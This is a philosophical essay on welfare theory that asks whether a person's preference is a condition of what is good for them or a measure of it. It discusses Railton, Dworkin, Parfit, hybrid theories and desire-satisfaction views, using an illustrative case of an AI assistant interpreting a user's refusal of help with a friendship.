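# Whether expressed preference is a condition of value or a measure of it

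## What it means for a preference to be a condition or a measure of value

Economists, doctors, governments and AI developers ask people what they prefer and use the answers to judge what would be good for them. Philosophers disagree about how preferences relate to what is good for a person. Some hold that nothing is good for a person unless the person favors it, which makes preference a condition of value. Others hold that the strength of a preference is the measure of the value, and still others treat a preference as evidence of a value that would exist without it. The dispute is part of the theory of welfare, or well-being, which means how well a life goes for the person living it.

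Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to help with a backlog of messages but says they do not want help keeping up one particular friendship. Earlier conversations give the assistant good reason to think the friendship matters a great deal for the user: the friend sat with them through an illness, and their worst months have been the ones when the two were out of touch. The refusal could bear on the value of the friendship in four ways.

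### Four roles for a preference

The friendship may do the user no good unless they favor it in some way, such as by wanting, enjoying or endorsing it. A preference in this role is a condition of the friendship's value to them, but has no effect on how much value it has.

The strength of the attitude may instead determine the amount of value. On this view, a user who cares twice as much about the friendship as another gains twice as much from it.

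A preference may also be the source of the value, so that the friendship is good for the user because they favor it. Pallies, who writes on theories of well-being, defines a "welfare attitude" as an attitude toward something in virtue of which that thing is good for the person. "In virtue of" means more than that the attitude is required. A friendship could require the user's favor and still be good because of something else, such as loyalty and a shared history. Favoring could also create value in a pastime with nothing else to recommend it, while friendship remained good even for people who don't care about it.

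If the preference is only evidence, the refusal changes what the assistant should believe about the friendship but not the friendship's value. The refusal is evidence because the user knows things about this friend that no message history contains, but the illness and the bad months are evidence too.

These roles answer different questions about the same thing, which makes them easy to confuse. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden, 2018) separates three questions: which things are good for a person, what makes them good, and how good the person's life is. A claim about the source of value answers the second question, and a claim about measure answers the third. A condition bears on the first by ruling out some things as good for the person at all.

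The source role has two versions, which Van Weelden calls the object view and the combo view. On the object view, the friendship itself is good for the user, and the desire for it only explains why. On the combo view, the combination of the friendship and the desire for it is good for the user, whether or not the user also desires that combination. The two views can imply the same level of well-being for everyone, but they differ on where the good is located, since only the object view allows that everything good for a person might lie outside their mind.

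### The two claims as formulas

Let V be the value of a thing for a person. Let g be how good the thing is for that person apart from any attitude to it, and let a be how strongly the person favors it, with zero for indifference and negative numbers for aversion.

On the pure condition view:

V = g if a > 0, and V = 0 otherwise

On the pure measure view, with k as a fixed positive number:

V = k × a

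An example with invented numbers, and with k = 1, shows how far apart the two views are. Suppose a friendship has g = 8 and the user favors it weakly, at a = 1. Its value is 8 on the condition view and 1 on the measure view. A computer game has g = 2 and the user loves it, at a = 6, so its value is 2 on the condition view and 6 on the measure view. The two views therefore disagree about which does the user more good. If the user stops caring about the friendship altogether (a = 0), both formulas give it a value of zero. On the condition view, this small change in attitude reduces its value from 8 to zero, and critics have objected to that result. If the user comes to dislike the friendship, at a = −2, it is worth nothing to them on the condition view but is bad for them on the measure view.

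Philosophers of well-being have named two general claims that underlie the formulas. The Benefit Constraint is the claim that something benefits a person only if they favor it to some extent. The Betterness Constraint is the claim that if a person values A more than B, B cannot add more to their welfare than A. Both concern only what people value for its own sake. The Betterness Constraint is weaker than the measure view because it fixes only the order of benefits. A rule that squared the strength of every positive attitude would also satisfy it, but would make the game worth 36 times as much as the weakly favored friendship instead of six times.

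The pure measure formula also satisfies the Benefit Constraint, since zero strength yields zero value. That result depends on where the formula's zero point is, not on the idea that strength fixes amount. A third theory could give everything a starting value of 3 and let attitudes determine the rest. This theory is unattractive but consistent, and it keeps the idea that strength fixes amount while violating the Benefit Constraint.

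| Theory | Friendship, weakly favored (g = 8, a = 1) | Game, strongly favored (g = 2, a = 6) | Friendship, not favored (g = 8, a = 0) | Benefit Constraint | Betterness Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition: V = g if a > 0, otherwise 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | holds | fails |
| Proportional measure: V = a | 1 | 6 | 0 | holds | holds |
| Measure with a floor: V = 3 + a | 4 | 9 | 3 | fails | holds |
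| Attitudes irrelevant: V = g | 8 | 2 | 8 | fails | fails |

So a theory may accept either claim, both, or neither, and an argument for one need not support the other.

Health policy offers an example of preference used as a measure of value but not a condition of it, and the preferences used are other people's. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, describes patients' health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers five areas of life, including pain and anxiety. In the newer version, as NICE's *Better data for better decisions* explains, patients choose one of five levels for each area, and a mathematical model called a value set converts the answers into a single number rating that state of health. The model comes from asking members of the public to judge different health states. NICE's manuals call for a representative sample of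 the UK population and a method in which people make choices. According to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a notice from the ABPI, the pharmaceutical industry's trade body, NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt a new value set to replace one in use since 2012.

The score for each health state is then multiplied by the years spent in it. If a treatment lifts a patient from a state scored 0.6 to one scored 0.8, and the improvement lasts five years, the gain is 0.2 × 5, or one quality-adjusted life year. Preferences determine the size of the gain, but the patient's own attitude to the new state is neither required for the gain to count nor used to measure it. Brouwer, Culyer and colleagues (2008), in *Welfarism vs. extra-welfarism*, defend the general practice and allow that the preferences used to value a treatment may properly come even from someone who would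 never use it.

### A zero point and a unit

To apply a condition, one has to know whether an attitude is above zero, and to apply a measure, one needs a unit for how far apart attitudes are. The proportional formula requires both a zero point and a unit, and ordinary preferences provide less of this information than one might expect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". Calling X good, or saying that someone desires X, involves only one thing. Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, points out that preferences therefore don't settle whether someone is in favor of an outcome. For example, someone's preferences might fit a scale that gives 5 to keeping a friendship and 2 to letting it lapse. Subtracting 4 from both scores gives 1 and −2. The person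 is in favor of both outcomes on the first scale but only of keeping the friendship on the second, and their preferences can't determine which scale is right because every preference, including those between gambles, is the same on both.

Logicians have proposed ways to define a zero point using only comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Brogan's 1919 proposal, on which a state of affairs is good if it is better than its negation. Chisholm and Sosa (1966) call a state good if it is better than some neutral state, meaning one that is neither better nor worse than its negation. Either definition could serve a condition view, provided that someone asks users whether they would rather have a thing than not have it. A user who ranks the friendship above the game has not answered that question about the friendship. Neither definition obviously answers Pruss's larger question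 of whether a person's desires are on the whole satisfied or frustrated, which a utilitarian needs to know to decide whether adding that person to the world makes it better.

Preferences also lack a common unit for comparing how much different people want something. Pruss imagines two people who both prefer a brownie to ice cream. Offered gambles between the two desserts, each picks the gamble with the better chance of a brownie, whatever the odds. Their preferences are identical, even though one may want the brownie badly and the other hardly at all. Someone with one brownie and one ice cream to hand out therefore cannot tell from these preferences who should get which.

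Adding a third option makes it possible to compare the strengths of one person's preferences. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944. Suppose the user ranks the friendship first, the game second and having neither last, and is indifferent between having the game for certain and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the friendship and a 60 percent chance of neither. If the friendship scores 10 and neither scores 0, the game scores 4, so the step from neither to the game is two-fifths of the step from neither to the friendship. This is an interval scale, like Celsius, on which ratios between differences are meaningful but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Doubling all of one person's scores leaves that person's preferences unchanged, so the scale cannot be used to tell whether the user's 10 is more or less than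 a friend's 10.

Pruss concludes that a theory that adds up satisfied desires needs a felt intensity of desire in addition to preferences, and doubts that anyone can put numbers on that intensity. This doubt is a much bigger problem for the measure view than for the condition view, which depends only on whether something is favored at all.

### Expressed, held, revealed and informed preferences

In the formulas, *a* stands for an attitude, but the assistant has only a sentence. An expressed preference is what a person says is better, or rates or ranks higher. A held preference is the comparative attitude itself, whether or not the person expresses it.

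Economists often infer preferences from people's choices instead, and call these revealed preferences. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938, hoping to do without mental states altogether. On the simplest rule, X is at least as good as Y for a person if they choose X from some set of options that includes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this can go wrong. Erna, a dinner guest, turns down the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, though she would take the apple if there were an orange there too. Applied to both choices, the rule implies that she is indifferent between an apple and no apple, even though she wants the apple.

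Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, makes a related distinction between wanting something in a merely behavioral sense, or being disposed to act to get it, and being genuinely attracted to it. A user who answers a friend's messages only out of duty wants to answer them only in the behavioral sense. Heathwood uses the distinction to decide which desires count toward welfare.

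An informed preference is one that a person would have under better conditions. Richard Arneson's 1989 version requires full relevant information, a calm mood, clear thinking and no errors of reasoning. Theories of welfare use informed preferences because people want things that would harm them, often out of ignorance. However, there seems to be no easy way to work out someone's informed preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances.

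Most of those who make preference a condition or a measure of value have held or informed preferences in mind. Hardly anyone thinks that saying "I like this" makes a thing good. Even for them, then, an expressed preference is evidence of the attitude on which value depends, whereas on the evidence view it is evidence of the value itself. In the example the evidence is poor, because the user was responding to an offer of help, not judging the friendship. They may be ashamed of having let the friend down, or may think that messages drafted by a machine would be an insult. If their real attitude is weakly favorable, at a = 1, and the assistant reads the refusal as indifference, it underestimates the friendship's value by 1 on the measure view and by the full 8 on the condition view.

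People also may not always have a preference to report. Some psychologists argue that people construct their overall preferences when asked, so the wording and setting of the question help shape the answer. To the extent that they are right, asking the user again tomorrow might produce a different preference, not just a different wording of the same one.

### Welfare and welfarism

Everything so far has been about what is good for the user. Philosophers also call this prudential value, and it is a separate matter from whether an outcome is good morally speaking, or good overall. Welfarism connects the two. It is the view that the moral value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of those in it. Amartya Sen's formulation, which Brouwer and colleagues quote, is "judging the goodness of states of affairs only by utility information". As a formula, with w for each person's welfare:

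moral value of an outcome = F(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

Classical utilitarians take F to be the sum. Other welfarists give more weight to the worse off, or to equality. Welfarism doesn't specify what welfare consists in, so someone can be a welfarist and reject both the condition view and the measure view.

Brouwer and colleagues list four tenets of standard welfare economics, including welfarism and individual sovereignty. Individual sovereignty holds that people are the best judges of what adds to their utility and how much it adds. The word "judges" suggests that preferences are evidence of value, since a judge can be wrong. But welfare economists usually define utility as a number that represents a person's preference ordering, so moving to a preferred state raises utility by definition, and the person can't be wrong about it.

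Welfarism turns a claim about one person's good into a claim about morality. The Benefit Constraint alone implies that a friendship the user does not favor does not benefit them, but it leaves open whether the world is better for containing it. G. E. Moore thought that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even with nobody there to see it, and someone could similarly think that a friendship makes the world better even if no one favors it. Welfarism adds that only welfare can make an outcome better. Since a thing that no one favors raises no one's welfare, it then has no positive moral value except as a means to something else. Similarly, if strength of preference fixes how much welfare people have, as the measure view holds, then under welfarism F depends only on the strengths of people's preferences.

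The conclusion holds only if no one favors the friendship, because the friend's welfare counts too. Suppose the friend favors it at a = 5, and its g is also 8 for them. On the condition view, the friendship is worth 0 to the user and 8 to the friend, so the utilitarian total is 8. On the measure view, the total is 5, assuming that a unit of one person's preference equals a unit of the other's.

Someone who rejects welfarism can accept the Benefit Constraint but reject the step from personal to moral value. For example, under what Brouwer and colleagues call extra-welfarism, a policymaker may count a gain in health as an improvement in itself, even if it adds nothing to the patient's utility.

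## The view that nothing is good for a person who does not favor it

On the condition view, knowledge, useful work and a large family do no good for a person who has them but feels nothing for them, however valuable they are in other respects. The main argument for the view is that a person's good has to suit that person, and something that could never appeal to them would not suit them.

### Railton and the resonance constraint

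Later writers usually quote a passage from Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986). Railton doubted that every normative judgment has to appeal to the person it concerns. Someone can owe a debt, for instance, without finding anything attractive in paying it. But he thought that a person's own intrinsic good must be connected with something that appeals to the person "in some degree", or that would do so "if he were rational and aware". He called a conception of someone's good without any such connection "intolerably alienated".

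The words "in some degree" mean that even slight attraction meets the condition, and they leave open whether stronger attraction means greater benefit. The words "if he were rational and aware" apply the test to a better-informed version of the person rather than the actual one. As Alwood explains in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* (2023), Railton identified a person's good with what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self chooses for the actual one, so in the friendship example, a fully informed version of the user would not need the friend's advice but might still want the real user to seek it.

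Philosophers now call this general idea the resonance constraint. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo uses Dale Dorsey's more exact version: something is good for a person only if the person takes the right sort of valuing attitude toward it. Fanciullo gives the example of Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames and demeans her. It seems wrong to insist that her job, family, and religion are nevertheless good for her.

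The example is persuasive partly because Ann's family and religion treat her so badly. An objective list theorist, who holds that certain things benefit people whether or not they want them, could agree that this family does her no good without appealing to her attitude, because a manipulative family is a poor example of the good that families can be. A fairer test would give Ann an affectionate family and a useful job, and suppose that she feels nothing for either. The resonance constraint still implies that neither does her any good, but that conclusion is much less obvious.

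The view gets better support from the number of rival theories that try to respect Railton's point. Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for people, and nobody is entirely indifferent to their own pleasure. Guy Fletcher, an objective list theorist, lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, and argues that each already involves some favorable attitude. For example, a person who felt no affection for anyone would have no friends. But involving a favorable attitude is a weaker requirement than Dorsey's constraint because, as Woodard points out in *Hybrid Theories*, someone might be happy without valuing happiness.

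Alwood thinks that talk of resonance conflates several demands. One is that a good must fit the person, but "fit" is a metaphor and rules out little until someone explains it. Another is that people have authority over what is good for them. Alwood sets this aside as question-begging, because deeming something good is itself an attitude, and the dispute is about whether attitudes are needed. The remaining demands are that people not be alienated from their good and that it not leave them emotionally cold.

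### Dworkin's endorsement constraint

According to the endorsement constraint of Ronald Dworkin, a legal and political philosopher, people benefit from something only if they endorse it, so nobody can improve a person's life against that person's convictions. Endorsing something here means judging it valuable, which requires more than attraction, because someone can want or enjoy a thing while judging it worthless.

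Dworkin used the endorsement constraint to argue against paternalism, interfering with people for their own good. In *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, Wilkinson (2003) adopts Dworkin's distinction between volitional and critical paternalism. Volitional paternalism makes people do what serves their existing aims, as a seat-belt law does for drivers who want to survive a crash. Critical paternalism imposes a way of life on people who do not think it good, on the ground that it is better for them.

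Dworkin argued that critical paternalism defeats itself. Suppose a government makes an unbeliever go to church because its officials think a religious life is the best kind. If churchgoing benefits only those who endorse it, the unbeliever is coerced and gains nothing. The argument works even if the officials are right about religious lives, so a liberal can use it without doubting that some lives are better than others.

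The main support for the constraint is an argument from integrity, by which Dworkin meant a fit between how people live and their convictions about how to live. People forced to live in ways they think wrong lack that fit, and Dworkin thought other goods in such a life could not make up for its absence.

Wilkinson replies that integrity does not support a ban on paternalism. In the ordinary sense, people lose their integrity through what they do themselves, such as abandoning a principle for money, and other people cannot directly take it from them. If the police march an unbeliever into church, he has not betrayed anything. Integrity can even favor interference. Dworkin, for example, discusses a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a blood transfusion against his convictions. If integrity were what mattered, his doctors would have a reason to refuse, yet Dworkin thought the man's right to autonomy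 required them to give him the blood.

Wilkinson also rejects the constraint itself. People make important mistakes about what is worth doing, and some of these mistakes make the constraint either unbelievable or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wanted. To take an invented case, suppose a man thinks his friendships are worthless only because he wrongly believes that all his friends are after his money. If his conviction counts, this factual error means that years of real friendship have done him no good. If convictions that rest on errors do not count, the constraint no longer protects the people who hold them from paternalism, and there could be a great many such people.

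Wolfe (1994) objects in *Liberalism and Paternalism* that Dworkin's argument concentrates on profound convictions. People also hold many convictions without much reflection, and the law inevitably helps to shape what they believe. An unbeliever's rejection of religion may be central to their life, but someone's opinion that gambling is harmless fun may be little more than a habit, and they hardly lose integrity if they can't act on it.

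Most of these objections concern what the constraint implies for governments. Someone could accept that integrity gives no protection against the state and still think that forced churchgoing does the unbeliever no good. The case of the man who misjudges his friends is a more serious problem, because it casts doubt on endorsement as a condition of benefit even when no one is interfering with him.

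### Adding objective goods

Favoring something could be necessary for benefiting from it without being sufficient. Richard Kraut imagined a man who spends his winters knocking down as many icicles as he can before they melt, with a hired crew and a fleet of trucks. Woodard adds that the man strongly wants to do this but gets no pleasure from it. In Kraut's view, the man's success does him no good. The same conclusion follows on hybrid theories, according to which something benefits a person only if the person favors it and it is worth favoring.

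The best-known proposal comes at the end of Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit describes how some hedonists imagine a person who has knowledge and is aware of beauty, but neither enjoys these states nor wants them to continue. The states then seem worthless, so the hedonists conclude that all their value lay in the person's liking them. Parfit answers that this assumes the value of a whole is just the sum of the values of its parts. He suggests that the good for people may be to have knowledge, love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them, and that either half alone may have "little or no value". If so, hedonists and objective list theorists each mistook a necessary condition for a sufficient one. Parfit offers this as a possibility and does not choose between the theories.

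Parfit's wording shifts between wanting these things and taking pleasure in them, perhaps because he suggests earlier in the appendix that the only thing all pleasures have in common is that people want them while having them. But a person can want something without enjoying it in the ordinary sense, as in another of Parfit's examples. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Those hours of clear thinking could have been good for Freud if the condition is wanting, but not if it is enjoyment in the ordinary sense.

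Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that well-being consists mainly in success in worthwhile goals, which include relationships and commitments as well as projects. People pursue their goals because they believe them to be worthwhile, but the belief does not make them so, and succeeding at something worthless does not add to a person's well-being. A goal that comes about without the person's own efforts does not add to it either. Raz thought that biological needs also affect how someone is faring.

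Raz requires people to pursue their goals wholeheartedly. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, quotes Raz's explanation that this mostly excludes resentment, self-hate, pathological self-doubt and similar attitudes. People do not have to reflect on an activity and endorse it, or want to go on wanting it. Raz even denied that, for something to be intrinsically good for a person, they must under normal conditions be content to have it and prefer having it to not having it. On Raz's view, a parent who has never asked whether raising children is worthwhile can benefit from raising them, but it is not clear that this parent has endorsed doing so in Dworkin's sense.

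Kagan, in *Well-being as enjoying the good* (2009), holds that the attitude has to be pleasure. People are well off when their lives contain objective goods and they enjoy having them. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, notes that a satisfied desire is not enough for Kagan, so reading poetry adds nothing to the well-being of someone who wants to be reading it but doesn't enjoy it. The pleasure also has to be in the good itself, so a bored reader of poetry does not meet the condition by enjoying a piece of chocolate while reading.

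It's harder to say when the enjoyment has to occur. Robert Adams, who held that well-being is "enjoyment of the excellent", described a woman who swims the English Channel. She is cold, tired and anxious for most of the swim, but savors the achievement afterward. Adams counted the swim as something she enjoys in her life. If she began to savor it only 30 years later, it would be less clear that she had enjoyed it in the relevant sense.

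Woodard sets out the structure that these theories share and calls it the joint necessity model. A thing X is part of a person S's well-being if, and only if, two conditions hold:

(a) S engages with X subjectively, for example by wanting or enjoying it; and

(b) X has objective value.

The two conditions together also explain why X is part of S's well-being. The model differs from pluralism, on which there are several kinds of benefit. A pluralist might say that pleasure is one benefit and achievement is another, so that someone could have either without the other. On the joint necessity model, usually, there is only one kind of benefit, and it takes both conditions to produce it. (Others use "hybrid" more loosely. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *Hybrid Goods*, apply it to goods whose value comes partly from attitudes and partly from objective features.)

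### Whether there is a benefit, and how large it is

Woodard's two conditions determine whether something benefits a person but not how much, so many formulas are compatible with them. In the earlier notation, a is how strongly the person favors a thing. On a hybrid theory, g has to stand for the thing's objective worth, which benefits the person only if they favor the thing. The table applies three possible rules to the earlier examples of the friendship and the game, and to Kraut's icicles. Under every rule, V is 0 if a is zero or negative.

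| Rule when a > 0 | Friendship, weakly favored (g = 8, a = 1) | Game, strongly favored (g = 2, a = 6) | Icicles, strongly favored (g = 0, a = 6) | Friendship, not favored (g = 8, a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = g | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| V = a × g | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| V = the smaller of a and g | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules satisfy the joint necessity model, because each gives a positive value only when the thing has worth and the person favors it. They differ on how much good the friendship does and whether it does more good than the game. Only the first rule is the pure condition view, because the second and third also make attitude part of the measure of value.

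Kagan's theory is of this mixed kind, since the amount of well-being can depend on how much pleasure a person takes in a good, as well as on the good's value and how fully the person has it. Parfit's suggestion does not specify the amount. The word "strongly" might only set a higher threshold, so that knowledge would not be good for someone who only mildly wanted it.

Railton's argument may give a reason to think that a person's attitude determines whether something benefits them but not how much. If attitude matters only because a person's good must not be alien to them, then any real attraction is enough, and stronger attraction does not increase the benefit. The size of the benefit can then depend on the thing itself, for example on how long a friendship has lasted and what the friends have done for each other. This reasoning assumes that people are either alienated from a thing or not.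 Alwood is willing to grant that alienation comes in degrees, and if it does, a weakly favored friendship might be partly alien to the person and so do them less good.

Heathwood's concert example, which Woodard discusses, also counts against the pure rule. Suppose you want to reward a friend with a concert, and Miles Davis's music is more worthy of enjoyment than Madonna's. Your friend would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert but would only mildly enjoy a Miles Davis one. If benefit depends on worth once there is any enjoyment, the Miles Davis concert is the better gift, which seems wrong. Woodard replies that only some hybrid theories imply this. If the concerts had the same numbers as the friendship and the game, Miles Davis would score 8 to Madonna's 2 under the first rule, but Madonna would score 12 to his 8 under the second.

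### Benefits without favor

Hooker argues that neither half of the joint necessity model is necessary. He imagines two lives that are as similar as possible except that one contains more of some candidate good, and asks which is better for the person living it. In one case, a man called Ajay has had some success in worthwhile pursuits. His life then gains a little passive pleasure, perhaps from a drink he savors before bed. Hooker thinks Ajay is now slightly better off, although the pleasure has nothing to do with any worthwhile goal.

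Raz had anticipated this kind of case. Stretching out in the sun or catching sight of a pretty rose is a real pleasure, but he thought it added to people's well-being only if it fitted in with their activities, as the rose does for a flower lover. Hooker agrees that such pleasures count for less, but thinks they still count for something.

Whoever is right, Ajay enjoys his drink, so it threatens only the further claim that a benefit must have objective worth, not the condition view itself. To refute the condition view, Hooker needs a benefit that the person does not favor, and offers a relationship that a woman did not choose and resented for years. She eventually sees that it was one of the most significant things in her life, and she might then think that she had been better off all along than she realized. Hooker argues that if this thought is true, it would have been true even if she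 had never had it. Her distress during those years was a loss, but it doesn't cancel the gain.

Hooker's example includes the woman's eventual change of heart, so anyone who agrees that the relationship was good for her may be responding to her endorsement at the end. Without that endorsement, the example describes a woman who resented a relationship until she died. It also matters what the relationship was like. If it contained moments of warmth that she refused to acknowledge, she favored something about it even while she resented it, but if it contained none, it is hard to see why it was good for her.

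Hurka imagines that Picasso paints, and Tiger Woods plays golf, only for the money. Each would count blades of grass instead if it paid more. Their lives are otherwise full of love and pleasure, so nobody can object that they are joyless. A strict hybrid theory implies that these lives are no better than if the two men had earned the same money counting grass. Hurka finds that hard to accept, because the painting and the golf are still excellent.

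Kagan responds to such cases by arguing that a person's life can be going fairly well even though the person is not particularly well off. The money-minded Picasso's life is better for containing a great achievement, but the achievement does not benefit him unless he enjoys it. Kagan had argued in earlier work that well-being is a state of the person. If that is right, only changes in the person can make someone better or worse off, whereas a life can contain much that does not change the person.

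This reply works better against Hurka than against Hooker. Hurka judges that Picasso's life is better, which Kagan can accept. But the woman in Hooker's example thinks that she was better off, and Kagan has to say that she is mistaken. Woodard points out that the reply also depends on people being able to tell which kind of value their intuitions are about, and a critic may insist that theirs are about well-being. However, Woodard also notes that hedonists deny that unenjoyed achievements add to well-being, and few philosophers think that this alone refutes hedonism. It should not be enough to refute a hybrid theory either.

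Another of Hurka's objections concerns why hybrid theories require an attitude at all. The attitude has to value the good for its own sake, so reading poetry only to impress someone doesn't count, however pleased the reader is to be doing it. On Hurka's account, the attitude adds value because it is fitting, meaning that it is the right response to its object, and whether it is fitting does not depend on what the person thinks. Fitting responses can also be negative, such as shame at one's own malice. If fit is what matters, such shame might add value to a life too, and favoring would not be special. Railton wanted a person's good to fit the person, so Hurka's interpretation, on which the person's attitude has to fit the good, undercuts the appeal to alienation.

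Woodard suggests that hybrid theorists could give up joint necessity and keep a looser idea, holism. Worth and enjoyment could each add to well-being on its own, and each could add more when the other is present. An unenjoyed achievement would then do a person some good, and an enjoyed one would do much more. This fits most people's reactions to Picasso and Ajay, but it abandons the condition view, because a person could benefit from something they did not favor at all.

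### How much alienation a theory can allow

Alwood argues that every theory of well-being allows people to be alienated from their own good. Suppose that John believes nothing can benefit him unless it brings him closer to God. He also satisfies some ordinary desires, but says that doing so did nothing for him. A desire theorist has to say that John benefited and failed to notice. If he makes this mistake systematically, perhaps even taking each benefit for a harm, he is substantially alienated from his own good. The example can be adapted to other theories, because people can be dogmatic about any mistaken view of well-being. It works even against the view that people make things good for themselves by deeming them good, since John might forget what he had deemed good.

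A defender of the condition view can accept most of this. John wants the things that benefit him, so he favors them. He doesn't believe that they benefit him, but few versions of the view require that belief. Alwood's argument does rule out a version on which people must recognize a benefit to receive it. It also gives a reason not to treat someone's statement that a thing "does nothing for me" as conclusive, since any theory must allow that such statements can be false. Alwood concedes that a weaker constraint, which forbids only complete alienation, is plausible. But objective theories can satisfy that constraint too, since people cannot be completely alienated from a pleasure they are feeling, even one they are trying to avoid.

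Fanciullo agrees that Dorsey's constraint is too demanding. Infants, cats and dogs probably cannot hold values, but they can certainly be well or badly off. The constraint also has a problem with some adults. An adult might fill their days with dancing, reading and good food, and enjoy all of it, but never take a valuing attitude toward any of these experiences. If valuing is required, that life is no better for the person than one spent staring without emotion at a wall.

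Fanciullo holds that merely wanting something is not enough to make it good for a person. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, and he sees nothing good in turning the radios on. He wants to turn them on only in Heathwood's behavioral sense, and it is hard to believe that he is any better off when he succeeds. Ann must be similarly motivated to attend her pointless meetings, since she goes to them.

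Fanciullo therefore requires affective engagement, his term for some positive feeling, however slight. Enjoyment, liking, and desire that comes with some warmth toward its object all count. Under his Engagement Constraint, something is intrinsically good for a person only if having it involves positive feeling in connection with it. The feeling need not be directed at the thing itself. Someone who does not value friendship but has found joy and affection with friends can still benefit from friendship. Ann gets no such feeling from her job, her family or her religion, so none of them is good for her.

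Fanciullo's constraint depends on the phrase "in connection with", and it's not clear how much that phrase covers. Suppose Picasso hates painting but enjoys the company in his studio. Whether his painting satisfies the constraint depends on whether the company is part of the activity of painting or only happens to go with it. Fanciullo also objects that, under Dorsey's resonance constraint, a single eccentric who did not value pleasure would refute the theory that pleasure is good for everyone, but his own constraint has a similar consequence, since a single person unmoved by what they know would refute the theory that knowledge is good for everyone. Fanciullo accepts this and would drop knowledge and religion from standard lists of goods. His constraint is narrower than Dorsey's, but it's still a substantial restriction, and Hooker and Hurka would reject it.

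### Which attitude is required

These writers all tie a person's good to an attitude, but they require different attitudes, and the same person can have one without another.

| Writer | What the condition requires | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Railton | The person would want themselves to want it, if fully informed and rational | A drink that someone craves because they do not know it is poisoned |
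| Dworkin | The person endorses it as valuable | Hymn singing, for someone who enjoys it but thinks it worthless |
| Parfit | The person strongly wants it, or takes pleasure in it | Knowledge that someone has no wish to keep |
| Raz | The person pursues it wholeheartedly | A career that someone resents |
| Kagan | The person enjoys having it | Reading that someone wants to do but finds dull |
| Fanciullo | Having it involves some positive feeling | Turning on radios for no reason |

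Whether the friendship in the earlier example can benefit the user depends on whose condition applies. For Railton, it matters that a fully informed user might give a lot of weight to the fact that their worst months came when they and the friend were out of touch. That fact is weaker evidence of whether the user endorses the friendship. If shame at having let the friend down has grown into self-hate, the user may no longer be pursuing the friendship in the way Raz required, even if they still enjoy the friend's company enough to meet Kagan's condition. For Fanciullo, the affection the user felt when the friend sat with them through the illness would count in the friendship's favor, at least for that period.

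None of these conditions requires the user to say anything, although Dworkin's comes closest, because people can usually put a conviction into words. To find out whether the friendship meets one of the conditions, the assistant would have to ask about a particular attitude. If it asked whether the user enjoys seeing the friend, the answer would bear directly on Kagan's condition and on Fanciullo's, but the user could truthfully say yes and still think the friendship was a waste of time.

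## The view that strength of preference fixes the amount of value

On the measure view, how good a friendship is for someone compared with, say, their work depends on how strongly they favor each. Knowing only that the friendship is good for them does not settle the comparison.

The best-known version of the view is the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare. In its simplest form, as Heathwood describes it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, getting what you want is good in itself for you, and not getting it is bad in itself. Nearly all its supporters add that the stronger the desire, the more a person benefits from getting the thing and the more they are harmed by not getting it. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, counts proportionality to strength as part of any minimally plausible version. A desire is satisfied when what the person wants happens, whether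 or not they know about it. In an example of Parfit's, an exile strongly wants his children to live good lives but can get no news of them. On this theory, he is better off if their lives go well.

Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, writes the theory as a sum. Let d be the strength of a desire, and let s be 1 if the desire is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. Then:

welfare = d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + … + dₙsₙ

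On this view, someone with satisfied desires of strengths 6 and 1 and a frustrated desire of strength 4 has a welfare of 7. Some versions also subtract the strength of frustrated desires, for a total of 3.

### The case for the measure view

On this view, a person's own priorities determine how much something is worth to them. If two sisters have equally good friends and equally interesting jobs, but one cares most about her work and the other about her friends, losing a job is a bigger loss for the first. The economist John Harsanyi called this idea "preference autonomy". In deciding what is good or bad for someone, he wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

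The view also needs no list of goods. Voorhoeve quotes Richard Arneson's image of the good as "an empty basket that is filled for each individual according to her considered evaluations". Desire theorists can still explain why lists of goods look plausible. Almost everyone wants friends and knowledge, so these seem to be good for everybody. If some strange person truly had no interest in them, Heathwood thinks the claim that they would do that person no good may be at least as plausible as the claim that they would benefit him. The theory also handles a case that is awkward for hedonists. If a woman is familiar with pleasure but wants other things more, it seems better for her to get the other things.

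List theories also face the practical problem of weighing one good against another. If friendship and knowledge are both good for people whatever they want, there must be some rate at which more of one makes up for less of the other, and it is hard to see what would fix it. On the measure view, the strength of the person's preferences fixes it. Someone who wants to finish a degree twice as much as they want to live near their friends gains, on balance, by moving away to study. The view also appealed to economists. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he needed something measurable and settled on what people would pay to get what they wanted. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself.

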